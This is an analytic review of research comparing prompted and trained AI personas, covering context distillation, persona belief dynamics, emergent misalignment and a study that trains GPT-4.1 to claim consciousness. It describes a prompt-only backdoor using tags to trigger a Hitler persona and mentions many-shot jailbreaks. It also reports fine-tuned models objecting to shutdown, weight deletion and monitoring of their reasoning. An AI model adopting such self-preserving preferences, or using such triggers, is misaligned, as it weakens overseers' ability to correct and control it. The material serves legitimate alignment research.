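To train a sarcastic system prompt into the weights, a developer would make two copies of the model, a teacher that has the prompt and a student that doesn't. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, answers a large set of customers' questions. The student then processes the same questions and answers, and training adjusts its weights so that the probabilities it gives to every possible next token, at each position, move closer to the teacher's.

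Let *c* be the prompt and *h* the text so far, meaning the question and the part of the answer already written. If *p* is the teacher's probability for the next token *w* and *q* is the student's, the loss at that position is

KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ_w *p*(*w* | *c*, *h*) log [ *p*(*w* | *c*, *h*) / *q*(*w* | *h*) ].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The full loss averages it over positions, answers and questions. Suppose the teacher starts its reply with "Obviously" 60% of the time and "Yes" 40% of the time, while the student's figures are 10% and 90%. The loss is 0.6 log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75. It falls to zero if the student also reaches 60% and 40%, and rises again if the student says "Obviously" more often than that. The loss therefore penalises a student for being more sarcastic than its teacher,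 as well as for being less sarcastic.

The choice of training questions matters as much here as it did for the patches. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) distilled short passages of text into Gemma 2 2B and then asked about them. When they trained on the same question they later asked, the student reached 98.8% of the score of a model that had the passage in its prompt. Training on 20 other questions about the passage gave 50.6%, and 100 questions gave 65.0%. Although the prompt contained all the information, the student learned mostly the parts that the training questions brought out. Likewise, a developer who distils a sarcastic prompt using only questions about shoes can't be sure that the student will be sarcastic on other subjects.

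Distilling each passage on 100 questions took over ten minutes. Doc-to-LoRA avoids the wait by training a second network to produce the change to the weights directly. This network processes a document once and outputs a LoRA adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product the software adds to one of the model's large weight matrices. The adapters in the main experiments have rank 8 for each stretch of up to 8,000 tokens. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the model with an adapter reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt, and making the adapter took less than a second.

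The network learned only from documents, and a persona prompt is an instruction, so the results for documents may not carry over to personas. Charakorn and colleagues tested something closer to an instruction by putting the question into the adapter and the document into the prompt. The answers then covered 58.7% of the words in the correct answer, against 74.0% in the normal arrangement and 18.5% for a model without the document. But they were so long-winded that only 4.4% of their words were relevant. The test was deliberately extreme and the network was trained for another purpose, so a version trained on instructions might do much better.

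### Learning from the student's own answers

In the older form of distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In use, it has to continue its own text, including its own mistakes, which it never met in training. Ye and colleagues therefore let the student write the answers, without the prompt, and use the teacher only to supply probabilities for each token. This is on-policy distillation. They also reverse the divergence, so that the loss becomes

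KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = Σ_w *q*(*w* | *h*) log [ *q*(*w* | *h*) / *p*(*w* | *c*, *h*) ].

Reversing the loss affects how varied the student's answers are. Suppose the prompted model replies with a dry joke half the time and open mockery the other half, while the student only ever makes the dry joke. Under the older loss, the student's penalty is infinite because it gives the mockery no probability. Under the reversed loss, the penalty is log 2, about 0.69. On-policy training can therefore produce a student that plays the role in only one of the prompted model's ways.

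Ye and colleagues distilled system prompts for answering medical questions and for judging whether a statement was harmful. On-policy distillation beat the older kind in five of the six combinations of model and task shown for equal-sized teachers and students, and it usually beat the prompt too. On the medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.4% without the prompt, 66.4% with it, 71.0% after the older distillation and 76.3% after the on-policy kind. To explain similar gains on mathematics and games, Ye and colleagues suggest that the student benefits from training questions the prompted model never had. A perfect copy of the prompted model would have scored 66.4% on the medical questions, so a distilled model can differ noticeably from the prompted model even when the training loss uses only the prompted model's probabilities.

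They also had Qwen3-8B write general advice to itself after solving mathematics problems. Putting this advice in the prompts of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B could make them worse at mathematics, but distilling it into them made them better. The comparison isn't fair, because the teacher in the distillation was the larger model with the advice in its own prompt. The small models were learning from a model that was better at mathematics as well as from the advice, so the opposite effects are not clear evidence against a single scale.

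### When the prompt comes back

One would expect a prompt to be harmless, if redundant, once a model has learned to behave as if it were there. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, tested this by distilling prompts with the on-policy method and then restoring them. In 8 of 14 combinations of model and task, the restored prompt lowered the score and turned many correct answers into wrong ones. Some examples:

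| Model and task | Original, no prompt | Original, with prompt | Distilled, no prompt | Distilled, prompt restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical questions | 60.0% | 73.2% | 74.8% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, harmful content | 60.8% | 74.1% | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, harmful content | 79.3% | 79.9% | 78.5% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 5.5% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 40.6% |
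| Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake (a navigation game) | 65.6% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B taught by Qwen3-4B, FrozenLake | 0.0% | 10.9% | 73.4% | 86.5% |

The table shows results for both models, each with and without the prompt. On the medical questions, the prompt raised the original Llama's score by 13.2 points and lowered the distilled model's by 9.5. Because these effects go in opposite directions, no change of scale could remove the interaction between model and prompt. When the prompt was added back, the distilled model missed 15.7% of the questions it had answered correctly without it.

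Restoring the prompt didn't always lower scores. The same Llama model judged harmful content better with its prompt restored, and the small Qwen model gained 13.1 points in FrozenLake, presumably because it hadn't yet learned everything in the prompt. Some of the eight drops are small, such as Llama 3.1 8B's from 75.3% to 74.2% on harmful content. Wang and colleagues trained each model only once, so another run might turn a drop that small into a gain. In the games and mathematics, they sampled answers at random from the model's probabilities, so some correct answers would have become wrong on a second try even without the prompt. On the medical questions they took the most probable answer, so random sampling can't explain the fall from 74.8% to 65.3%.

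Charakorn and colleagues saw a mild opposite effect with Doc-to-LoRA. On two tests with long documents, a model that already had the adapter did slightly better when it also had the document in its prompt. They didn't see this with short passages. They guess that the model relies on its weights when a long text is cut off or hard to search.

Wang and colleagues blame the drops on the loss, which compares the teacher with the student only when the student has no prompt, so training doesn't control what the student does when it has one. The two-dimensional patch illustrates what can go wrong. The patched matrix [1 0; 1 1] turns (1, 0) into the desired (1, 1). If the prompt is then added back, the attention output is already (1, 1), and the matrix turns it into (1, 2), applying the prompt's effect twice. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens inside the distilled models.

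Wang and colleagues removed most of the damage by adding a second term to the loss, which penalises the student for answering differently when the prompt is present. In 12 of the 14 combinations, this reduced the share of correct answers that the prompt spoiled. On the medical questions, Llama 3.2 3B then scored 74.7% without the prompt and 75.3% with it. But the extra term did harm where the prompt was still useful, cutting the small Qwen model's score with the prompt in FrozenLake from 86.5% to 70.1%. Whether a trained-in prompt clashes with the original therefore depends on how the developer trained it.

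None of these prompts was a persona. If a sarcastic prompt were distilled into an assistant and then added back, the assistant might become more sarcastic, less sarcastic or worse at its job. The drops in accuracy might also come from giving the model too much of the same advice. Running the original model with two medical prompts would test this.

### The closest match to a prompted persona

When the teacher and the student start as the same model, context distillation keeps the student from picking up another model's style. The prompted and distilled versions also come from the same description, and neither has examples that the other lacks, apart from the training questions. Distillation trains the student to be sarcastic as often as the prompted model is, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on a file of sarcastic replies trains it to be sarcastic in every reply.

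For these reasons, of the trained personas that current methods can produce, a distilled one most closely matches a prompted one. *Open Character Training*, a public method for shaping an assistant's persona, already includes a distillation stage. Developers could also distill self-descriptions, such as a prompt that tells the model it is a conscious AI.

The match between the two assistants still needs checking, since Ye and colleagues' students often outscored the models they copied. If the two are equally sarcastic on new questions similar to the training questions, but differ on unfamiliar subjects, in long conversations or when a user asks them to stop, neither the wording of the persona nor another model's style can explain the difference. The remaining explanations are whether the persona was prompted or trained, and which questions were used in training. Repeating the distillation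 with a wider set of questions would help to separate these two. If the gap closes as the questions become more varied, as it partly did for Charakorn and colleagues' passages, it came from the narrow range of training questions.

A distilled persona also lets an experimenter vary the training method while keeping the persona in the weights. The experimenter could compare the distilled assistant with one fine-tuned on another model's sarcastic replies and one trained on articles that describe the assistant as sarcastic. If only the assistant fine-tuned on replies stays sarcastic when asked to stop, the cause is probably its training data rather than the fact that its persona is in the weights.

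Like other fine-tuning, distillation has side effects. Wang and colleagues found that distilling a medical prompt into Llama 3.1 8B made it substantially worse at judging harmful content, a task that was not part of the training. The control for a student distilled from a sarcastic prompt would be a second student distilled from a neutral prompt of the same length on the same questions.

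## The same facts in the prompt and in the training data

Context distillation copies a prompt's effect into the weights. Researchers can also put a set of facts or sample answers in one model's prompt and train another model on the same set. If both methods work only by giving the model evidence about which character to play, enough of the same evidence should produce the same persona either way. Facts about a famous person's life produce the persona with both methods, but lists of old-fashioned bird names have so far produced one only through training. Trained models also fail at simple inferences that models make easily when the facts are in their prompt.

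### Examples as evidence for a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, give a formula for the combined effect of examples in a prompt. Each example counts as evidence for or against the hypothesis that the model should answer as a certain persona. The researchers call the result the model's belief, but they measure the probability of the persona's answers.

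If *p* is that probability, their belief-dynamics model is

log [*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *b* + γ*N*^(1−α) + *am*.

- *N* is the number of examples in the prompt.
- *b* is the log-odds of the persona with no examples, and is well below zero for a persona the model rarely shows.
- γ is the weight that the examples carry.
- α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. If it were zero, every example would add the same amount.
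- *m* is the strength of any activation steering, and *a* converts it into log-odds.

Suppose a sarcastic persona has *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and nobody steers the model. The log-odds are then −4 + √*N*.

| Examples in the prompt | Log-odds | Chance of a sarcastic answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% |

The first few examples do little, the next few dozen do most of the work, and after that the probability has almost nowhere left to rise. Plotted against √*N*, the result is an S-shaped curve. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the midpoint, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

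*N** = [−(*b* + *am*) / γ]^(1/(1−α)).

Here that is 16. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds would bring it down to 4.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas that its training discourages: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist and two kinds of nihilist. The prompts contained up to 128 exchanges in which the user asked whether the model would say a certain sentence and the model answered yes or no as the persona would. The researchers fitted *a*, *b*, γ and α to the model's average answers at some steering strengths, then predicted its answers at the others. Predictions and answers correlated at 0.98, and predicted and actual midpoints at 0.97. The fit is very good, but the task is narrow because the examples had exactly the same form as the test questions. The formula fits averages better than individual prompts.

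*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) gives some evidence that activations change in a similar way. It describes a chat model's activations as a mixture of three vectors, one for each persona. As statements by one persona accumulated in the prompt, that persona's share of the mixture rose to 0.96 on average. The shares had to add up to 1, so the method could not detect a fourth persona.

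The formula has no term for training, and Bigelow and colleagues did no fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues propose that training works in the same way. In their persona selection model, pre-training gives a model a probability distribution over characters. Each later training example makes the characters who would give that reply to that input more probable and the others less probable. Some uncertainty remains after training, and the prompt reduces it further. They explain many-shot jailbreaks, which are prompts containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, as overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

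The persona selection model is a theory in words and predicts no particular curve. Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in a 2026 project for the MATS research programme, instead extended the belief-dynamics model to fine-tuning and proposed that the log-odds of a persona are a simple sum:

log-odds = prior + Δ_SFT + Δ_ICL.

The prior comes from all the model's earlier training, Δ_SFT comes from fine-tuning on the persona, and Δ_ICL comes from examples in the prompt. If this is right, prompting and fine-tuning differ only in how far they move a model along one scale.

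### Harmless facts about Hitler

The experiments grew out of a finding by Betley and colleagues (2025) that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmless answers can change its persona in general, an effect known as weird generalization. In an example that Marks and colleagues recount, a model trained to use archaic names for birds answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and said that the United States had 38 states. Another model, trained to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, behaved like the evil one of the first film when told that the year was 1984. Training on facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his taste in music and his daily habits, had a similar effect, though no single fact identified him and none was objectionable.

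Berczi and colleagues put facts of this last kind in the prompt. Each was a question with a first-person answer, such as that the speaker was born in Austria near the German border. After a given number of facts, they asked one of ten questions. Five were about identity: the model's full name, birth town, birth year, mother's name and father's name. The other five tested alignment, meaning whether the model still gave the harmless answers expected of an assistant. These questions covered what the model would do as ruler of the world, what it thought about women and men, what single wish it had, which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and three philosophical thoughts about humans and AIs. They asked each question in its own conversation, with 20 repetitions, giving 100 answers per measure for each number of facts. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the identity answers matched Hitler and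 scored the others for alignment from 0 to 100.

Llama 3.3 70B gave Hitler's identity in half of its answers after about 6 facts and in nearly all of them after 15. The rise followed the S-shaped curve of the belief-dynamics model. Alignment fell as it did, from about 92 to about 53. Berczi and colleagues also give a lower figure, 20–30% at 32 facts, and don't reconcile the two. GPT-4.1 levelled off at about 90% on identity and stayed at 70–80% on alignment.

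The alignment scores are more interesting than the identity answers, because a model could work out that the facts describe Hitler and give his mother's name without taking on anything else about him. The facts don't include his opinions on women or on ruling the world. But the size of the drop in alignment depends on the questions. Llama's score fell only from about 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38 questions, because many of them, especially those about AI and society, leave a Hitler persona little room to answer differently.

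Qwen3-Next 80B and GPT-OSS 120B showed the same pattern as Llama, although GPT-OSS needed more facts. The effect also extended to other personas. Prompts with 32 facts about Lincoln, Washington or Franklin Roosevelt produced answers fitting a president 40–60% of the time. With Terminator examples set in 1984, GPT-4.1 gave evil answers 44% of the time after one example and levelled off at 70–79%, while Llama reached only about 30% after 32. GPT-4.1 was therefore much easier than Llama to turn into the Terminator, although it was harder to turn into Hitler. The formula can accommodate this by giving each persona its own *b* and γ in each model, but then values fitted to one persona can't be used to predict the effect of another.

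Sturgeon and colleagues tried the same procedure on Llama 3.3 70B with 15 historical personas, five of which were general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. With 32 facts in the prompt, the model adopted the right identity in 50.4% of answers on average, with rates of 80–100% for the more famous figures and 0% for obscure ones. A judge rated how well the prompted model's general outlook stayed in character at 30 out of 100, compared with 87 for the versions they had fine-tuned.

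That gap does not show that prompting with facts is a weaker method, because the fine-tuned versions had learned from 300 answers in the persona's own voice and kept their persona prompt during the test. The spread between famous and obscure figures fits the idea of a prior, since a model can hardly identify someone from hints if pre-training taught it little about them. It fits the riddle explanation equally well. (On whether the model comes to represent the persona's opinions as true, which is a different matter, Sturgeon and colleagues found little change from the facts in the prompt.)

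### Tags and counter-evidence

If prompting and training add to the same total, facts in the prompt should also be able to subtract from what training added. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 facts about Hitler for five epochs (passes through the data). They then filled the prompt with counter-evidence in the form of ordinary answers, such as that an AI doesn't wear glasses because it has no physical form.

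After the second epoch, the counter-evidence recovered 68% of the alignment that the model had lost. After the fifth, it recovered only 14%. Berczi and colleagues describe the later persona as having "crystallised", but subtracting the same amount from the persona's log-odds at both stages could also produce such a drop, without a change of kind. Before any counter-evidence, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time after the second epoch and 99% after the fifth, or 0.9 and 4.6 in log-odds. If the counter-evidence subtracted 3 from each, the first rate would fall to 11% and the second only to 83%. The figure of 3 is invented, and the recovery rates measure alignment, not identity, but the example shows that the same counter-evidence can have a much smaller effect on how often a model identifies as a persona when that persona is stronger.

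In the models from the first two epochs, the first 4 to 8 pieces of counter-evidence made the model more likely to identify as Hitler, but in the formula counter-evidence can only lower the odds. Berczi and colleagues think that the question-and-answer format resembled the training data and briefly triggered the persona, before the content of the answers outweighed it. If so, the format and content of an example can push the model in opposite directions, and the number of examples is too crude a measure of dose.

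The format matters just as much when researchers choose it deliberately. In one experiment, they mixed equal numbers of Hitler facts and ordinary assistant answers in the prompt, and put tags around only the Hitler facts. Llama then answered almost every tagged question as Hitler, and stayed closer to its usual behaviour on untagged ones. When they tagged the ordinary answers instead, Llama answered as Hitler when the questions were untagged. This is a backdoor, a hidden trigger for different behaviour, created using only the text in the prompt.

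Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on tagged facts also tied the persona to the tags, with 60% of tagged answers matching Hitler. Tagged counter-evidence cut this to 0%, while untagged counter-evidence seemed to raise it to 72%. That rise may be chance, since 12 points is less than two standard errors if each figure rests on 100 answers, as elsewhere in the study. Either way, only the tagged counter-evidence lowered the figure. Berczi and colleagues conclude that the model keeps separate beliefs for questions with and without the tag. If so, prompting and training could still share a scale, but there would have to be a separate scale for each setting the model can tell apart.

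A trained persona that resists a prompt may still change with further training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 harmless training examples completely suppressed misalignment in a model that had learned to write insecure code. This result can't be compared directly with the 14%, because the persona and the amount of training were different. A fair comparison would give the fifth-epoch Hitler model the same counter-evidence in the prompt in one test and as further training in another.

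### Bird names, dishes and cities

The best evidence against a common scale comes from three other datasets that Betley and colleagues had used for fine-tuning: the archaic bird names, names of Israeli dishes and names of German cities. Berczi and colleagues also tried these in the prompt, with up to 90 examples, and none produced any noticeable change of persona, although training on such data had.

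Berczi and colleagues suggest that prompting works only when the examples point to a character that is well represented in the pre-training data, as Hitler is and a nineteenth-century bird lover perhaps isn't. This helps explain why Hitler facts work better than bird names, but not why training works better than prompting on the same bird names. Fine-tuning on a few bird names can't teach a model that the United States once had 38 states, so that knowledge, and presumably the outlook that goes with it, must already have been in the model and available to both methods.

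A simpler explanation is that the doses were unequal. In the earlier example with *b* = −4 and α = 0.5, suppose each bird name carries a tenth of the weight of a sarcastic reply, so γ is 0.1. The midpoint then moves from 16 examples to 1,600. With 90 examples, the chance of a nineteenth-century answer would have risen only from 1.8% to 4.5%, which is easy to miss in 100 answers. Repeating the examples in training can also strengthen their effect. With the same 90 Hitler facts, GPT-4.1 reached 71% after two epochs and 99% after five.

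If *b* and γ can take any value, this defence can account for every failure, so the formula needs to make a prediction that could turn out wrong. One such prediction is that the probability of a nineteenth-century answer should rise gradually as bird names are added to the prompt, even while the model almost never gives such an answer. Researchers could measure this from the model's token probabilities, and current models accept prompts long enough for thousands of names. If the probability stayed flat over thousands of examples, that would be strong evidence for a difference in kind, provided that the same model changed persona after training on those examples.

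It might stay flat because a list of old bird names in a prompt can be explained by the conversation being a quiz about old bird names. That explanation fits every example and implies nothing about who is answering. Training on the same examples changes the weights used in every conversation, so an explanation specific to one conversation may no longer be enough. Berczi and colleagues allow for something similar when they contrast broad characters with "narrow patches" that cover a single type of question, but nobody has shown that prompting leads to narrow patches more often than training does.

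Prompts were much more effective in a study with more evenly matched material. Wu and colleagues trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to give the models a belief about themselves. On kinds of question that training had not covered, the models became 14 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose replies expressing that belief. The most effective prompt for each model produced shifts of 7 to 21 points. The prompts that contained training reactions also described the person, so the study doesn't show how effective the reactions would have been in a prompt on their own.

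Wu and colleagues also checked whether the models simply preferred replies worded like the material they had been given. After they controlled for this similarity, the effect of training remained, but the effect of a description in the prompt fell from 0.28 to 0.02 on their measure. The prompted models may therefore have been matching words, while the trained models had learned something more general. The difference could again come from the material, because a description states a belief outright and a reaction to a late bus does not. Repeating the check with a prompt that contains only reactions would show whether it does.

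### Bad examples and broad misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a form of weird generalization caused by harmful examples. A model trained on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without being asked to, starts to behave badly in general and may say that it wants to harm humans. This is unsurprising under the persona selection model, because people who slip security holes into other people's programs are more often malicious or sarcastic than the average assistant.

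Fine-tuned models usually give misaligned answers at modest rates. Sturgeon and colleagues trained or obtained three such models, which gave misaligned answers to open questions in 6%, 10% and 12.6% of cases, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. The models Wu and colleagues used for comparison reached 8.9–17.4%. *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* (Afonin and colleagues, 2026) reports that narrow examples in a prompt can also make a model broadly misaligned, so this can happen without changing the weights.

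Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, directly compared fine-tuning with prompting and concluded that they are fundamentally different. They used three methods to make each of four models misbehave: fine-tuning it on insecure code, telling it in the system prompt to be evil, and putting eight evil answers to general questions in its prompt. They then gave every version 2,000 ordinary user requests and had GPT-5.4 score the answers for evil from 0 to 100.

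They also measured how closely each request resembled the insecure code by comparing the activations each produced in the original model. They argue that if a fine-tuned model had simply switched to an evil character, it should act evil on every request, however little the request resembled the code.

| Method | Average evil score | Correlation between distance and evil |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
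| System prompt telling the model to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers in the prompt | 17.5 | +0.43 |

The fine-tuned models clearly behaved worst on requests that resembled their training data, and the prompted models on average did not. This is good evidence that training did not completely change the models' character. It is much weaker evidence about how prompting and training differ in general, because Li and colleagues measured each request's distance from the insecure code, which the prompted models never received. The eight evil answers would probably have the most effect on requests that resemble those eight questions, but the study didn't measure that. The results also varied widely between models. Under the evil system prompt, the correlation was −0.66 for Olmo 3.1 32B, almost the same as after fine-tuning, but +0.69 for Gemma 3 27B.

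The average scores can't be used to rank the routes either, because eight demonstrations are few and an instruction to be evil asks for bad behaviour directly. A fair comparison would need the insecure code itself in the prompt, in increasing amounts.

Another experiment in the same paper is relevant to Berczi's puzzling counter-evidence. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code with the same content, and insecure code as advice, then trained models on the new versions. Changing the format cut misalignment by about half on average. The format of an example therefore matters in training, as it does in prompts, and two studies that use "the same" facts in different formats may differ in how strongly those facts affect the model.

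### Facts in reverse

Many different answers can fit a persona, so a model can match the persona without drawing any definite conclusion from the facts. Tests of reasoning are stricter, and models do better on them when the facts are in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or in the training data. Some of these facts were one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. One says that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gives the description and asks the model to pick the right name from four.

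With all the sentences in its prompt, the model chose correctly nearly every time. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, its accuracy was close to zero, a failure called the reversal curse. Guessing would have given 25%, but the fine-tuned model always chose names that had come at the end of a training sentence. Its score therefore reflects a bias learned in training as well as a failure to make the inference.

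The gap between prompting and fine-tuning was smaller on other material. On sentences with made-up words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", prompting did less well on reversals, though still better than fine-tuning. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also hurt the prompted model. When the facts formed a connected body of knowledge, about 110 categories of animals and objects with their properties, fine-tuning alone managed some reversals, perhaps because other facts gave the model another way to reach the answer. Prompting still did better on reversals and on combining two facts into a third, but it had almost no advantage when the model had to work out everything about a category from the one fact that it belonged to a larger one. On some of these tests, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning.

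Lampinen and colleagues largely removed the disadvantage of training relative to prompting by changing the training data. They put the documents in a model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set matched prompting and in many cases beat it. The added conclusions already followed from the original documents, but the model had to be trained on them explicitly.

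*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examines what changes inside a model when it learns to reverse facts. Ordinary next-word training left accuracy near 0% on the paper's tests, even though the models saw many other facts in both directions. Training that sometimes hid the first name and made the model predict it from the rest of the sentence raised accuracy on the celebrities to 45% in Gemma 3 4B and to 86% in BERT, an older model that processes text in both directions. Accuracy went back to 0% when training never hid the first name but was otherwise the same.

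Even the successful models seemed to store "A is greater than B" and "B is less than A" separately rather than as one fact. The activations for the two statements were far apart, and a simple classifier could not tell such a pair from certain pairs of different facts. The classifier may have missed a more complicated link between the two statements.

In the bird-name experiment, training on a few old words gave the model a whole outlook, while 90 examples in a prompt did not. The results here go the other way, since a prompt supported logical inferences that training on the same sentences did not. If one model showed both effects on the same data, that would be a double dissociation, which a difference in strength alone can't produce. So far, the two effects come from different models and different facts. The success of the enlarged training set also suggests that the failed inferences are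 due to one way of training, not to weights in general.

Suppose a developer invents an assistant called Vela and a company called Northwind. If the developer puts "Vela is the assistant made by Northwind" in the prompt, the model should easily name both Vela's maker and Northwind's assistant. If the developer instead trains the model on many sentences that begin with "Vela", the model will probably learn to name the maker, but may well be unable to answer when a user asks what Northwind's assistant is called.

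"Who are you?" is harder still, because it mentions neither name. A system prompt that begins "You are Vela" identifies the model as Vela, but articles about Vela don't. Similarly, the model trained on articles about Pangolin answered in German only when its prompt named Pangolin. Training on conversations in which the assistant introduces itself as Vela would fix that question, but the model could still fail to answer the one about Northwind. Nobody appears to have tested this with a real assistant's name, but Lampinen and colleagues' remedy should work here too. The training data would need to include sentences that start with Vela, sentences that start with Northwind, and conversations in which the user asks the assistant who it is.

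## Being told to be conscious and being trained to say so

In one experiment on what a model says about its own nature, rather than its name, a prompt had a much larger effect than training. Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to say that it was conscious. The model then expressed opinions that weren't in its training data, such as sadness about being shut down. When they used a system prompt to tell the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, it generally shifted towards the same opinions, but by much more.

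### 600 answers about being conscious

GPT-4.1 normally denies that it is conscious or has feelings. Chua and colleagues trained it on 600 short questions and answers in which an AI says it is conscious and has emotions. They designed the answers so that the model would still call itself an AI, and it always did when asked. They then tested it on 20 preferences the training data didn't cover, using single questions and longer conversations run by an automated auditor.

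The largest changes concerned self-preservation, autonomy and privacy. The fine-tuned model objected to being shut down, having its weights deleted and having its persona changed. It expressed a wish for more independence and a lasting memory, expressed dislike of people monitoring its written reasoning, and said that it deserved moral consideration. Neither its attitude to red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, nor its interest in having a body clearly changed. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed in the same directions after training, but less.

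Training a model to say anything odd about itself might have had similar effects. To check, Chua and colleagues trained one control version to say that it was running on a toaster and another to say that it wasn't conscious. The toaster version behaved much like the original model. A version trained to claim that it was a conscious human behaved somewhat differently from the one that claimed to be a conscious AI. The new preferences therefore seem to depend on what the model claims to be, not just on whether it has learned a strange claim.

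One likely source of these preferences is the human writing in the pre-training data, where conscious beings usually want to live, keep their thoughts private and have rights. A model that calls itself conscious may just give the opinions that tend to go with that claim. This would explain why the prompt and the training shifted preferences in the same directions, since both would draw on the same associations. But almost any theory of the two routes would predict this, so the shared direction is weak evidence that they differ only in strength. A stricter test would weaken the prompt until it shifted one preference, such as the one about shutdown, as much as the training did, and then compare the two routes' effects on the other 19.

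### Why the prompt had the larger effect

Lambert ranks training above prompting, and many developers would expect the same. But one prompt had a larger effect than 600 training examples, so the ranking doesn't always hold. This doesn't show that prompts are stronger in general, because nobody matched the strength of the prompt to that of the training. Six hundred short answers make a small training run, and a larger one might have had more effect than the prompt. Chua and colleagues couldn't have matched the prompted and trained versions simply by how often each claims to be conscious, since both may nearly always do so.

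The behaviour the prompt requests also differs from the behaviour in the training data. A reader of the study tried a system prompt that introduces an important role-playing scenario, tells the model to answer "as if you are a conscious AI with emotions", and forbids it to deny being conscious. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 both complied. Conscious AIs in popular fiction often plead not to be switched off, so a model told to play one is likely to plead too. The fine-tuned model was instead trained on examples of an AI calmly answering questions about itself, with no instruction to play a role.

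Prompts don't have to tell a model to play a role. Chua and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 with SOUL.md, a template from the agent software OpenClaw, which describes an identity instead: "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." These lines don't mention consciousness, though, so they don't match the training data either. The prompts in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) direct a model's attention to its own processing, and models then report experiences without being told to play a conscious being. Suppressing internal features linked to role-play made such reports more common, which is hard to explain if they are only a performance. A fair comparison with training could use a prompt of this kind, or include some of the 600 answers in the prompt as examples.

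### Distilling the role

The same reader proposed context distillation as a better comparison. Chua and colleagues had trained GPT-4.1 on answers unlike its usual writing, and the reader thought the training might have spread to other opinions only for that reason. The reader suggested having GPT-4.1 answer the same 600 questions with the role-play prompt, then training it on those answers without the prompt. If the reader was right, the new preferences would be weaker than in the original experiment.

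Chua replied that the toaster answers were just as foreign to the model and had not changed its preferences. But he agreed that more evidence would help, and warned that the prompted model's answers would need filtering. If the model answered a question about feelings by saying it felt angry when shut down, the training data would contain the preference the experiment was meant to test. Answers that mentioned role-playing would also need to be removed.

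Chua then ran the experiment with the same training settings and number of examples. Training on the model's own answers changed its preferences more than the original training had, the opposite of what the reader had expected. After seeing the result, Chua suggested that the prompted model wrote longer answers and talked much more about its consciousness and emotions, so each example expressed more of the identity. The prompted model still showed the strongest preferences overall.

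These results come from a discussion thread and are less complete than the main study, but they make the original comparison easier to interpret. Two training runs with the same number of examples had clearly different effects, so the number of examples is a poor measure of how strong the training is. Changing what the training answers contained narrowed the gap between prompting and training, so some of that gap was due to their content.

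The rest of the gap could also come from the narrow range of training questions, since the student was trained only on questions about its own consciousness. A narrow range partly explained the gap for the passages that Charakorn and colleagues distilled. Here, a wider range would include questions about shutdown and monitoring, so the experiment could no longer show that the preferences arise without being taught. An experimenter could avoid this problem by training on half of the 20 topics and testing on the other half.

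### What the "I" refers to

A prompt can also tell a model what to identify with. *The Artificial Self* gave models a system prompt that identified them with, for example, their weights or their character. Each model then read descriptions of alternative identities and rated how much it would like to switch to each, from strongly against to strongly in favour. Of the seven descriptions, models consistently rated lowest a version of the weights identity with contradictory statements mixed in. The study suggests that a model predicts text more easily from a coherent description of who is writing.

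A follow-up experiment, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, tested whether models would also reject a contradictory identity that they already had. It used coherent and contradictory forms of six identities, including the weights, a single conversation, the character and the line of successive versions. Five models produced 29,400 ratings. On average, they rated each coherent identity above its contradictory form. But when the system prompt assigned a contradictory identity, that identity received the highest average rating in 36 of 48 combinations of assigned identity and alternatives, and the second highest in the other 12.

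The models reached these ratings in different ways. GPT-4o rarely mentioned the contradictions, and Grok 4.3 found them in the other descriptions but almost never in its own. Both preferred the assigned identity in every combination. Claude Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions but sometimes found a reason to discount them. In one answer it treated the contradictory sentences as insertions by a tester and judged only the rest. GPT-5.2 preferred a minimal prompt to all the identities offered, and when it referred to itself it usually seemed to mean its ordinary assistant persona. It still rated contradictory identities higher when they were assigned to it.

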